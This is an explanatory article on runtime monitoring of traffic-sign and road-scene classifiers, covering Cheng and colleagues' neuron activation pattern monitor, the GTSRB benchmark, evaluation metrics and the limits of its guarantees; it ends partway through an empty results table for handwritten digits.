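# Checking Traffic-Sign and Road-Scene Classifiers Against Their Training Data While the Car Drives

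## Why check a traffic-sign classifier's decisions while the car is driving?

Runtime monitoring of a neural network means checking its decisions one at a time while it is in use. This supplements the accuracy measurements that engineers usually make on a set of test images before they release the network. In a car, the network may be a classifier that receives a small camera image of a traffic sign and returns the kind of sign, such as a stop sign or a speed limit of 50. A runtime monitor runs beside the classifier and accepts or flags each decision.

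In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed a monitor that compares a neural network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on the training images, and warns when it finds nothing similar. They had automated driving in mind, and their test cases included German traffic signs. Such a warning can help when none of the classifier's available answers fits the image.

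### From pixels to a class

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and adds a constant. In many networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a result v becomes max(0, v). A neuron is "on" if its output is positive, which can loosely mean that the image contains some feature, and "off" if its output is zero.

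Cheng and colleagues trained a small network on German traffic signs. Its two convolutional layers have 40 and 20 filters, which slide five-by-five windows across each layer's input and respond to local patterns. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every two-by-two block. The next two layers have 240 and 84 neurons, both with ReLUs, and the final layer has 43 outputs, one for each kind of sign. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled images until the output for the correct class tends to be the largest.

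The network's decision is the class with the largest output. It therefore assigns one of its 43 classes to every image, even an image of tree bark or of a sign introduced after the network was trained, because it has no output for "none of these". A designer can add an output for unknown signs, but the network then has to learn from examples when to use it, and no set of examples covers everything a camera may see.

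### Why a confident answer can be wrong

Most classifiers also report a confidence. They obtain it from the outputs v₁ to v₄₃ by the softmax function, which gives class k the share

pₖ = exp(vₖ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(v₄₃)).

The shares that softmax produces are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. With three classes and outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the leading class gets 67%. If the outputs are five times larger (10, 5 and 0), the same class gets over 99%. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the outputs. It compares the known classes with one another, and the gap can be wide even for an image that belongs to none of them.

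Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this observation into a theorem. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays inside one region, where the gaps between the outputs grow in proportion to that number and the confidence in one class approaches 100%. The only condition is that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, which a normally trained network is unlikely to violate. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs unbounded inputs and pixel values have an upper limit. Hein and colleagues also found a way of training that lowers the confidence on noise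 and on unrelated pictures. Their proof shows that nothing in the design of an ordinary ReLU network makes confidence fall as inputs become stranger.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a traffic-sign reader running on hardware inside a vehicle. The system could label a sign as one of 41 classes or as "unknown". It labelled a large directional board "unknown" with 91% confidence, and the board's format was indeed missing from its training data. But it wrongly assigned another unfamiliar sign to one of the known classes, with confidence well above the 60% threshold for accepting a label. The system's safeguards did not apply to this error because they act only on small or low-confidence detections.

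Researchers also check whether a classifier's confidence is right on average, so that about nine in ten of the decisions made at 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *From Snow to Rain* (2026) applies to sign images with snow and rain at five strengths. Good calibration is useful, but it does not show which one of those ten decisions is wrong.

### The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

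The sign images that Cheng and colleagues used come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public dataset with 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of video recorded in daylight on German roads in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They cropped each sign from the frame with a narrow margin, so every image shows one sign and little else.

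As a car approaches a sign, its camera captures many images of it. The early ones are small and coarse, and the later ones are large and often blurred. Stallkamp and colleagues call such a sequence a track. They discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images, kept 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track, and dropped classes with fewer than nine tracks. This left 51,840 images, of which 12,630 are in the test set. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) gives 39,209 as the size of the training set, though these two figures add up to one image fewer than the total.

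No physical sign appears in both the training set and the test set. This is good practice, but the test is smaller than the number of images suggests. At 30 images per sign, the 12,630 test images show only 421 physical signs, and errors cluster by sign. In the 2011 competition, a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning system's errors. It was so overexposed in half of its images that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. A monitor that happened to flag that sign would score noticeably better.

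The winner, a committee of several networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. The best human participant reached 99.22%, and the average for 32 people was 98.84%. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) trained a modern network on GTSRB, and it scored 99.9% on the benchmark's own held-out images. That rate would leave about 13 errors in 12,630 images, which is hardly enough to measure how well a monitor finds them.

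The same network did much worse on pictures from elsewhere. Sielemann and colleagues rendered artificial images of the same 43 kinds of sign, with varied dirt, lighting and camera faults, and the network scored between 87% and 89% on them. A network trained on the artificial images scored 98% on the real ones. This difference suggests that GTSRB's training images cover a rather narrow range of appearances. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 19 models on a worldwide collection with all German images removed, then tested them on GTSRB. The best model scored 95.0%. On the full collection, with 454 classes, the best model in their main comparison scored 95.3%.

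GTSRB also omits most of what a car has to do with a sign. Someone has already found the sign in the scene and cropped it. The test images are shuffled, so the classifier cannot combine successive views, as a car could. The benchmark involves no driving decision, and its official score counts every error equally, although some are more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible confusion in GTSRB from 0 to 2 by its danger. Mistaking a 30 limit for an 80 limit gets a 2, while mistaking it for a 20 limit gets a 1.

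### What the monitor does, and how to score it

The monitor does not change the classifier, which assigns each image a class as usual. The monitor reads the values of an inner layer (in the network described above, the layer of 84 neurons just before the output) and checks whether correctly classified training images of that class produced similar values. It then reports the result alongside the classifier's decision. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a network classifies a scooter as a car. The monitor can report only that the pattern inside the network resembles none recorded for cars, not that the object is a scooter.

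Every decision then falls into one of four cells. Suppose that a classifier handles 1,000 images and gets 980 right, and that a monitor flags 61 of its decisions:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Decision is right | 931 (normal operation) | 49 (false alarms) |
| Decision is wrong | 8 (missed errors) | 12 (caught errors) |

Recall is the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of alarms that concern wrong decisions, here 12 of 61, or about 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of right decisions that the monitor flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Filling in such a table requires the correct labels, which nobody has on the road. While driving, the car can record only which column each decision falls in, alarm or no alarm.

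The monitor's precision depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. If the same monitor checks a classifier with 99.9% accuracy, 1,000 images produce one error and 999 correct decisions, and about 50 of those correct decisions set off an alarm. Even if the monitor catches the one error, about 98% of its alarms are false, although its false alarm rate has not changed. It is therefore hard to judge a monitor's usefulness from its recall or false alarm rate without also knowing the classifier's error rate.

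Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the engineer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong decisions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong decision scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so a monitor with a high AUROC may still produce mostly false alarms.

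Some studies use the same words for how well a monitor separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. That is a different quantity, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly.

### New signs, fog and ordinary mistakes

In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) sort the inputs that lead to wrong decisions by what has gone wrong. Some of their categories concern out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

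A new class of sign is the clearest case. The collection by Sielemann and colleagues includes German signs that first appeared in 2020, long after the GTSRB recordings. A GTSRB classifier will always misclassify these signs because the right answer is not among its outputs. If the car receives an alarm for such a sign, running the same classifier again will not correct the error.

Fog, darkness or a faulty sensor changes how a sign looks but not what it means, which Ferreira and colleagues call covariate shift. The network may or may not still classify the sign correctly. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary classifiers were only about 50% accurate on GTSRB's ten largest classes when the brightness changed. Bad weather is not always so harmful. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system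 that detects signs with a camera and a laser scanner. It missed 0.72% of signs in fog and 0.52% in clear weather, but only 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. A monitor that flagged every snowy image would mostly have interrupted this system when it was working correctly.

The content of a scene can also shift, for example when a known kind of object appears in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck. Attackers can also alter an input to make a network fail.

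An in-distribution error occurs when the network misclassifies a familiar kind of image. On GTSRB, such errors are mostly between signs of the same family. The classifier recognises the round shape of a speed limit but misreads the digits, or recognises a warning triangle but confuses the icon. Errors are more common on small images. For a standard network, Zhao and colleagues measured 92.6% accuracy on their whole test set and 87.7% on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. Small images are also common in the training data, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar activity has less to detect than it would with a new class.

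### Failures in simulation and on the road

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how unfamiliar scenes affect complete driving systems, using seven recent driving models and 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that the standard simulator does not offer, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, so any difference in driving is due to that change. The models' success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. For TransFuser++, which did best on the altered routes, it dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%.

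The most drastic case was a wall across the road, which in most variants was printed with a life-size picture of a road. The four strongest models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. TransFuser++ did not react to the wall either, although it has a laser scanner as well as cameras.

Altered stop signs affected the models' driving much less. Three of the four models handled signs with stickers or snow on them the same way as unaltered signs. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop violations in 33% of the scenarios instead of 6% because it stopped too far from the line, although it had recognised the signs. In another scenario, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to drive on at full speed. A monitor that checks recognition would find no error there, because the recognition was correct. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and their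 experiment did not include runtime monitors.

Real vehicles have trouble with unusual road scenes too. In June 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo decided to recall 3,871 of its automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the events to its system wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

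A monitor on a perception network addresses only one of the two causes, the failure to recognise something, and the filing has no breakdown of the Bay Area events by cause. It also contains no test of a runtime monitor, so it is not evidence that one would have kept the cars out. Waymo's remedy was a software update, which all its driverless vehicles had by 29 June. The update improves the recognition of construction zones, changes their priority relative to other hazards, and makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one.

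## How does a monitor tell whether training data support a decision?

The monitor that Cheng and colleagues proposed describes the network's internal state coarsely, by listing which neurons of one layer are on. It works as follows:

1. After training, engineers pass every training image through the finished network once more, without changing its weights.
2. They keep only the images that the network classifies correctly.
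3. For each of these images, they record which neurons of one late ReLU layer are on. The resulting string of ones and zeros is the image's activation pattern.
4. They store the patterns in separate sets, one for each class.
5. They enlarge each set with all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ (gamma) positions, where γ is a small whole number of their choosing.
6. While the car drives, the network classifies each new image, and the monitor looks up the image's pattern in the set for the predicted class. If the pattern is missing, the monitor raises an alarm.

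### Recording the patterns

The monitor reads a late layer because pixels are a poor basis for comparing images. Two photographs of the same stop sign, taken at noon and at dusk, can differ in almost every pixel. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers it impossible to describe a set of training images compactly by their pixel values. Neurons close to the output generally respond to larger features of the object.

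For an image x, let v₁ to v_d be the outputs of the d neurons in the monitored layer. The activation pattern is

pat(x) = (p(v₁), …, p(v_d)), where p(v) = 1 if v > 0, and p(v) = 0 otherwise.

The definition ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so outputs of 0.01 and 50 both count as 1. Only the monitored layer has to consist of ReLUs. The rest of the network can be any size and use other functions.

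Engineers discard the misclassified training images, because otherwise the pattern behind a mistake would later count as support for the same mistake. On traffic signs this removes very few images, since the network classified 99.98% of its training images correctly. Keeping a separate set of patterns for each decision matters more, because a pattern stored only for "no entry" then does not support the decision "stop". A pattern can still be in two sets, in which case it supports either decision.

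### The comfort zone

A new photograph of a familiar sign often produces a pattern of on and off neurons that differs slightly from the patterns of all the training images in its class. To tolerate small differences, Cheng and colleagues use the Hamming distance between two patterns, which is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, the pattern 001 has a Hamming distance of 1 from 101 and 3 from 110.

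The comfort zone of class c, written Z(c, γ), grows from the recorded patterns one step at a time:

- Z(c, 0) = the set of pat(x) for all training images x of class c that the network assigns to class c.
- For γ > 0, Z(c, γ) = Z(c, γ − 1) together with every pattern at Hamming distance 1 from some pattern in Z(c, γ − 1).

Each step allows one more flip, so Z(c, γ) contains exactly the patterns within γ flips of a recorded one. The monitor consists of these zones, one per class, all with the same γ.

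Cheng and colleagues illustrate a single step with a layer of three neurons and one recorded pattern, so that Z(c, 0) = {001}. Flipping the first, second and third neurons in turn gives 101, 011 and 000, so Z(c, 1) = {001, 101, 011, 000}, which is half of the eight possible patterns. With γ = 2 the zone contains every pattern except 110, and with γ = 3 it contains all eight, so the monitor could never raise an alarm.

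*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for using the number of flips to measure similarity. Once the on-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network computes a linear function of its input, described by a matrix, plus a constant. If one neuron changes state, the matrix changes by a rank-one term, so the difference depends on the input only through a single weighted sum. Two images with nearly the same pattern therefore undergo nearly the same kind of processing, even if their pixels have little in common. This is a reasonable motivation for the measure, but a rank-one difference can still be large. The argument also concerns the states in all layers, while the monitor reads only one.

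### How the monitor stores and searches a zone

Even a small γ can add hundreds of patterns for each recorded one, and a computer in a car has little time to search a long list. Cheng and colleagues therefore store each zone as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure from the design of digital circuits. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, describes it as a graph without loops that represents a function of yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are the neurons, and the function returns "yes" if a pattern is in the zone.

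Each node of the graph tests one neuron and has two exits, "on" and "off". Every path tests the neurons in the same order, skips those that don't affect the result, and ends at "inside" or "outside". The BDD stores identical parts of the graph only once.

For the zone {001}, the BDD has three nodes, which check that the first neuron is off, the second is off and the third is on. The enlarged zone {001, 101, 011, 000} works like this:

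- If the first and second neurons are both off, the pattern is inside, whatever the third neuron does.
- If exactly one of them is on, the pattern is inside only if the third neuron is on.
- If both are on, the pattern is outside.

This BDD needs one node for the first neuron, two for the second and one for the third, which two paths share. The zone has four times as many patterns as before, but the BDD has grown only from three nodes to four.

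A lookup follows one path from the top of the graph to an end. No path tests a neuron twice, so a layer of 84 neurons requires at most 84 tests, and lookup time grows at most linearly with the number of neurons. Lookup time does not depend on how many training images went into the zone, and a larger γ does not raise its upper limit.

Enlarging the zone is just as convenient. The program uses an operation called existential quantification, which in effect deletes the condition on one neuron. The result contains every pattern that would be in the zone for at least one state of that neuron, on or off. Starting from {001}, applying the operation to each of the three neurons separately gives {−01}, {0−1} and {00−}, where the dash stands for either value. The union of these sets is the enlarged zone of four patterns. The program repeats this process for each step up to γ. For 21 neurons and γ =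 3, that makes 63 quantifications per class, and the program never has to list the patterns one by one.

A dash adds no tests to a BDD. As Cheng points out, the set 1−−0 contains four patterns, but the BDD tests only the first and last of the four neurons.

The graph's weakness is its size, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, though Bryant reports that it remains manageable in most applications. The order in which the graph tests the neurons can greatly affect its size, and finding the best order is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, recommend using rules of thumb to search for a good order before the monitor goes into the car. They also describe a later design that stores the recorded patterns as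 rows of a table instead of using BDDs. A graphics processor compares the new pattern with many rows at once and counts the differing positions. With this design, the set doesn't have to be enlarged in advance, but the workload grows with the number of recorded patterns.

### Choosing which neurons to monitor

Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit of a BDD at around 200 variables, and many layers have more neurons than that, so they monitor only the neurons that matter most for a given class c. For each neuron i, they calculate the derivative ∂n_c/∂n_i, the rate at which the output for class c changes with the neuron's value. They keep the neurons with large derivatives, whether positive or negative.

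The derivative is easy to calculate for the layer directly before the output. The output for class c is a weighted sum of that layer's neuron values plus a constant, so its derivative with respect to neuron i's value is the weight connecting neuron i to class c. If that weight is 2, raising the neuron's value by 0.5 raises the class's output by 1. A neuron with a weight of −2 is equally informative, because the same increase in its value lowers the class's output by 1.

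For traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign and kept 21 (25%) of the monitored layer's 84 neurons. A BDD could have handled all 84, but they kept fewer to make the monitor more tolerant. The other 63 neurons can take any state without causing an alarm, so each 21-digit pattern covers 2⁶³ (about nine billion billion) patterns of the full layer.

Selecting neurons by weight has a drawback, however, because a decision for "stop" also depends on how low the other 42 outputs are. A neuron that barely affects the "stop" output may strongly affect "no entry". If the monitor for "stop" leaves out that neuron, it also leaves out evidence that the sign might be a different one.

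### How large should gamma be?

With 21 monitored neurons, there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible patterns. A single recorded pattern admits all those that differ from it in up to γ positions. For γ = 3 their number is

1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562,

where the four terms count the patterns with zero, one, two and three flips. The zone grows quickly with γ:

| γ | Patterns that one recorded pattern admits | Share of all possible patterns |
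|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00005% |
| 1 | 22 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 232 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,562 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 7,547 | 0.36% |

Each recorded pattern adds at most 0.07% of all possible patterns to the zone for γ = 3, but a class has many training images. If 500 recorded patterns lay so far apart that their surroundings never overlapped, the zone would contain 781,000 patterns, or 37% of all that are possible. Patterns of one class tend to resemble each other, so a real zone is probably much smaller. The same γ is far stricter in a larger layer, so its value means little without the number of monitored neurons. With all 84 neurons, three flips admit 98,855 patterns per recorded one, out of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ possible patterns.

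If γ is too small, the monitor treats ordinary variation as a lack of support, and most of its alarms are false. At γ = 0, for instance, it flagged about a third of the validation images of traffic signs, ten times the share that the network got wrong. If γ is too large, the zone covers nearly everything the network does, and the monitor raises no alarm even when the network fails.

The training images cannot help choose γ, because the correctly classified ones are all inside their zones by construction and cause no false alarms at any γ. Cheng and colleagues instead use a separate set of labelled validation images, which should resemble what the car will meet. They raise γ step by step and count how many images the monitor flags and how many of those the network misclassified. They want an alarm to mean that an error is likely, but they give no numerical rule for when to stop raising γ.

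Each zone contains all the smaller ones, so if the monitor flags an image at γ = 3, it would also flag it at γ = 0, 1 and 2. Raising γ can therefore remove false alarms, but it cannot catch any new errors and may miss some that a smaller γ would catch. Whether to raise it depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which the Hamming distance does not measure.

### What an alarm proves

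Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" for their monitor and argue that it makes certification for safety-critical use relatively easy. Their reasoning comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. The zone is an over-approximation of the recorded patterns, which means that it contains all of them and possibly more. Here it includes every pattern within γ flips of a recorded one. An alarm for class c, raised when a new pattern lies outside the zone, therefore proves that the pattern differs from that of every correctly classified training image of class c in more than γ monitored neurons.

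This conclusion requires no assumption about which images the car will encounter. Cheng and colleagues see this as an advantage over statistical detectors, whose guarantees hold only with some probability. They argue that in automated driving the test data will very likely differ from the real world, which makes a probability measured on the test data hard to certify. The monitor is also guaranteed not to raise an alarm on any training image that the network classified correctly, unlike a detector whose threshold is set to accept 95% of the training images.

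The guarantee is correct, but it covers only whether a pattern belongs to a set that the engineers defined. An alarm does not show that the decision is wrong. A network may well recognise a stop sign from an angle that produces a new combination of active neurons, and in the traffic-sign experiment almost half of the alarms at γ = 3 were for correct decisions. An alarm also does not prove that the image is unlike all the training data. The zone of the predicted class is built without training images of other classes or images that the network misclassified, so one of those may have produced exactly the same pattern.

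Later descriptions of the guarantee vary in scope. In *nn-dependability-kit*, which presents a software toolbox that includes the monitor, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) correctly claim soundness only for the similarity measure, the distance between patterns. Cheng writes that a warning implies that no training input is "close", as defined by the network's features. This is true of the monitor in that paper, which pools the patterns of all training images instead of separating them by class. In both cases, how much "close" means for road signs depends on whether the chosen neurons capture what makes two signs alike, and no proof covers that.

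The guarantee also lapses if engineers retrain the layers up to the monitored one, because the same image may then produce a different pattern. They have to record all the patterns again. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem when improving a network that already has a monitor by freezing every layer up to the monitored one and retraining only the later layers.

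The guarantee makes certification easier in one respect, because an assessor can check the program against a short definition and repeat any lookup with the same result. But the assessor also needs to know how many dangerous errors will pass without an alarm, and the guarantee sets no limit on that number. The sure guarantee also avoids an assumption about the data that is needed to estimate how likely an alarm is to indicate an error. For that estimate, Cheng and colleagues have to assume that the share of errors among the flagged images is the same on the road as in the validation set. The choice of γ also depends on the validation set.

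### What silence proves

If the monitor raises no warning, the new pattern is within γ flips of at least one pattern recorded for the predicted class, but it may never have occurred in training. At γ = 3, there are 1,562 patterns within reach of a recorded one, counting the recorded pattern itself, and the algorithm may have added up to 1,561 of them without any training image producing them. The 63 neurons that the monitor doesn't check may also be in a combination that never occurred in training.

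In 2022, Cheng and colleagues studied such gaps in a related kind of monitor, which accepts ranges of neuron values. They took sample points from accepted regions with no training data nearby and passed them through the remaining layers of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network assigned high confidence to many of these points. Because the points were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often a camera image would fall in such a region.

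A decision can also be wrong when the monitor raises no warning, even if the new pattern matches a recorded one exactly. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that the output for class A equals the value of the first and the output for class B equals the value of the second. A training image of class A produces the values 2 and 1, so the pattern 11 enters the zone for A. Later a blurred sign of class B produces 2 and 1.9. The network wrongly chooses A, and the monitor accepts the decision because the pattern is again 11. The pattern omits the neurons' exact values, which would have shown that the decision was close.

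Other information is lost before it reaches the monitor. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network from the carmaker Audi that suggests where a car should drive next. They trained a classifier to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes from the values in the network's late layers, but it did hardly better than chance. They suspect that the network discards whatever it does not need for its output. If so, a monitor on a late layer cannot detect that an image is unusual in a respect that the network ignores, even if the network should take it into account.

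To prove that a pattern determines the network's answer, engineers would have to show that every possible input with that pattern leads to the same class. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) attempt this with formal verification in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. Their patterns require some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leave the rest free. A verification program then tries to prove that all inputs with the pattern receive the intended class. One of their methods frees neurons one at a time and keeps each change only if the proof still succeeds. The monitor's γ also loosens a pattern, but without this check.

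Geng and colleagues illustrate the approach with a network that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. For one type of encounter, their loosened pattern covered 32% of the inputs for which "weak left" is the right advice, while proofs for small neighbourhoods around three reference points covered only 4%. For VGG-19, a large image network, they could estimate which neurons matter, but formally verifying the resulting patterns remained impractical. Even a successful proof would establish only what the network outputs, and a network can be consistently wrong. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) explains that a pattern capturing exactly the inputs of one class usually cannot be obtained, because nobody has the true labels of all possible inputs and training does not guarantee that a network learns the ideal patterns.

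The absence of a warning from the monitor can be stronger evidence when it confirms an assumption in a proof. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues recorded the range of values that the training data produced in a late layer. They then tried to prove that the remaining layers could not give certain dangerous outputs for any values within that range. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the values for each image stay within the range. If they do, the proof applies to that image. Cheng and colleagues could rule out that the network suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but not that it suggests driving straight on. The proof also depends on a second, smaller network recognising bends to the right without error.

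Cheng later co-wrote *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), which is more cautious about guarantees in general. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues observe that existing methods do not achieve provable safety guarantees, and they consider a guarantee that excludes all failures infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They note that a monitor that rejected every input would make the network safe but useless. They instead propose statistical guarantees of the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". Their monitor would group recorded behaviour into regions, estimate the error rate in each, and estimate how often future inputs will fall into one of these regions. They leave combining these estimates into a single bound to future work.

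This does not contradict the 2018 guarantee, because it can be certain that a pattern belongs to a stored set even when the decision is only probably correct. But it reintroduces the kind of claim that Cheng and colleagues called hard to certify at the time. If the network correctly classifies 299 independent images from one region, one can state with 95% confidence that its error rate there is below 1%. The images must come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Correctly classified training images cannot be used, because selecting them has already removed the errors. They may also not be independent, since 299 GTSRB images might show only ten physical signs.

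## How many wrong decisions did the first monitor catch?

In 2018 Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on German traffic signs and on handwritten digits. At the largest γ they tried on each, it caught 6 of at least 8 wrong decisions about traffic signs and 19 of about 119 wrong decisions about digits. These counts are inferred, because they published only percentages.

### The two networks

The digits came from MNIST, a public collection of small grey images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. The network that classifies them has two convolutional layers, then layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, and ten outputs. Cheng and colleagues monitored the 40-neuron layer. They mention no further restriction, so the monitor presumably covered all 40 neurons and all ten digits. The traffic-sign monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of 84 neurons.

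The digit network classified 99.34% of its training images and 98.81% of its validation images correctly. The traffic-sign network reached 99.98% in training but 96.73% in validation. Its validation error rate of 3.27% is high for GTSRB, where the winner of the 2011 competition misclassified 0.54% of the test images.

Cheng and colleagues then raised γ one step at a time. At each step, they recorded the share of validation images that the monitor flagged and the monitor's precision, which is the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified. They did not report recall.

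### Stop signs: six errors in eleven alarms

The first two columns of figures below are the published results for traffic signs. The other three are inferred.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were wrong | Alarms (inferred) | Errors caught (inferred) | False alarms (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 | 7 | 10 |
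| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The inference works because each percentage must come from whole numbers of images. The smallest total that fits all eight percentages is 240. For example, 79 of 240 is 32.92%, and 8 of 79 is 10.13%. Two percentages differ from the exact fractions by one in the last digit, which looks like uneven rounding. A multiple of 240 would also fit, but 240 is plausible for one kind of sign because the benchmark's official validation set is a quarter of its 51,840 images, or about 300 for each of the 43 classes.

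The published error rate of 3.27% cannot describe the same images as the monitor's rows in the table. Recall, the share of errors the monitor catches, equals the flagged share times the precision, divided by the error rate. At γ = 0 this gives 32.92% × 10.13% / 3.27%, or 102%, which is impossible because recall cannot exceed 100%. The 3.27% must be the network's error rate on all kinds of sign, while the monitor's rows cover a smaller group of images.

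Cheng and colleagues emphasise a 54.54% chance that a flagged decision is wrong, but this figure comes from 6 errors in 11 alarms. Even if the 11 images were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 23% to 83%. The alarms did find errors more often than chance would. If the 240 images contained 8 errors in all, 11 images picked at random would include 0.4 errors on average. But 11 alarms are too few to establish whether most alarms flag wrong decisions.

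Recall is also uncertain. The monitor caught 8 errors at γ = 0 but may have missed others at every γ. At γ = 3 it caught 6, so its recall was at most 75%. It also flagged 5 of at most 232 correct decisions, a false alarm rate of at least 2.2%. If the classifier were right 99.9% of the time, the same false alarm rate would reduce the monitor's precision to about 4% at best.

### Which images did the monitor check?

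Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the stop-sign test used images of actual stop signs or images that the network classified as stop signs. The difference affects what the experiment measured.

If the images were real stop signs, every error was a stop sign that the network took for something else. In a car, the monitor would compare such an image with the zone of the class the network chose, such as "no entry". That zone did not exist in the experiment, so the monitor could only have compared the image with the stop-sign zone. This is probably easier than the real task, because a pattern that leads the network away from "stop" is more likely to lie outside the stop-sign zone.

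If the test images were those that the network classified as stop signs, the lookup was the same one a car would perform. In that case, the errors were other signs that the network mistook for stop signs, and the test would include no stop signs that the network missed. Missed stop signs are usually more dangerous, because driving through a junction puts a car at greater risk than stopping unnecessarily.

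The figure of 240 is more likely to be the number of real stop signs than the number of images the network classified as stop signs. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, and 240 is eight times 30. The number of images classified as stop signs could take any value, and only one number in 30 is a multiple of 30, although a coincidence is still possible.

If the 240 images show only eight physical signs, they are much weaker evidence than 240 independent images would be. Stallkamp and colleagues point out that cars pass stop signs slowly, which produces long runs of nearly identical frames. They kept 30 images per sign, but dirt on a sign or a branch in front of it can still affect most of those. All six errors that the monitor caught at γ = 3 could come from one badly lit sign. The interval from 23% to 83% is valid only for independent images, so in that case it would be too narrow.

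The split between training and validation images also matters, but Cheng and colleagues do not describe it. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues kept all images of a physical sign in the same part of the dataset. A random split of single images would put frames of the same sign on both sides, and the monitor would then compare many validation images with near copies from the training set. The gap between 99.98% accuracy in training and 96.73% in validation suggests that this did not happen, but the evidence is indirect.

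Cheng and colleagues conclude that the monitor would raise no alarm for 95.42% of its operating time if conditions stayed the same, but that figure is a share of images, not driving time. The 11 alarms average more than one for each of the eight signs, though they may all have concerned one or two signs.

### Handwritten digits: higher precision, lower recall

The digit experiment is larger and easier to interpret. MNIST comes with 10,000 test images, and if Cheng and colleagues used these for validation, the error rate of 1.19% means 119 errors. The counts again follow from the percentages:

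| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were wrong | Alarms (inferred) | Errors caught (inferred) | Recall (inferred) | Errors among accepted decisions (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
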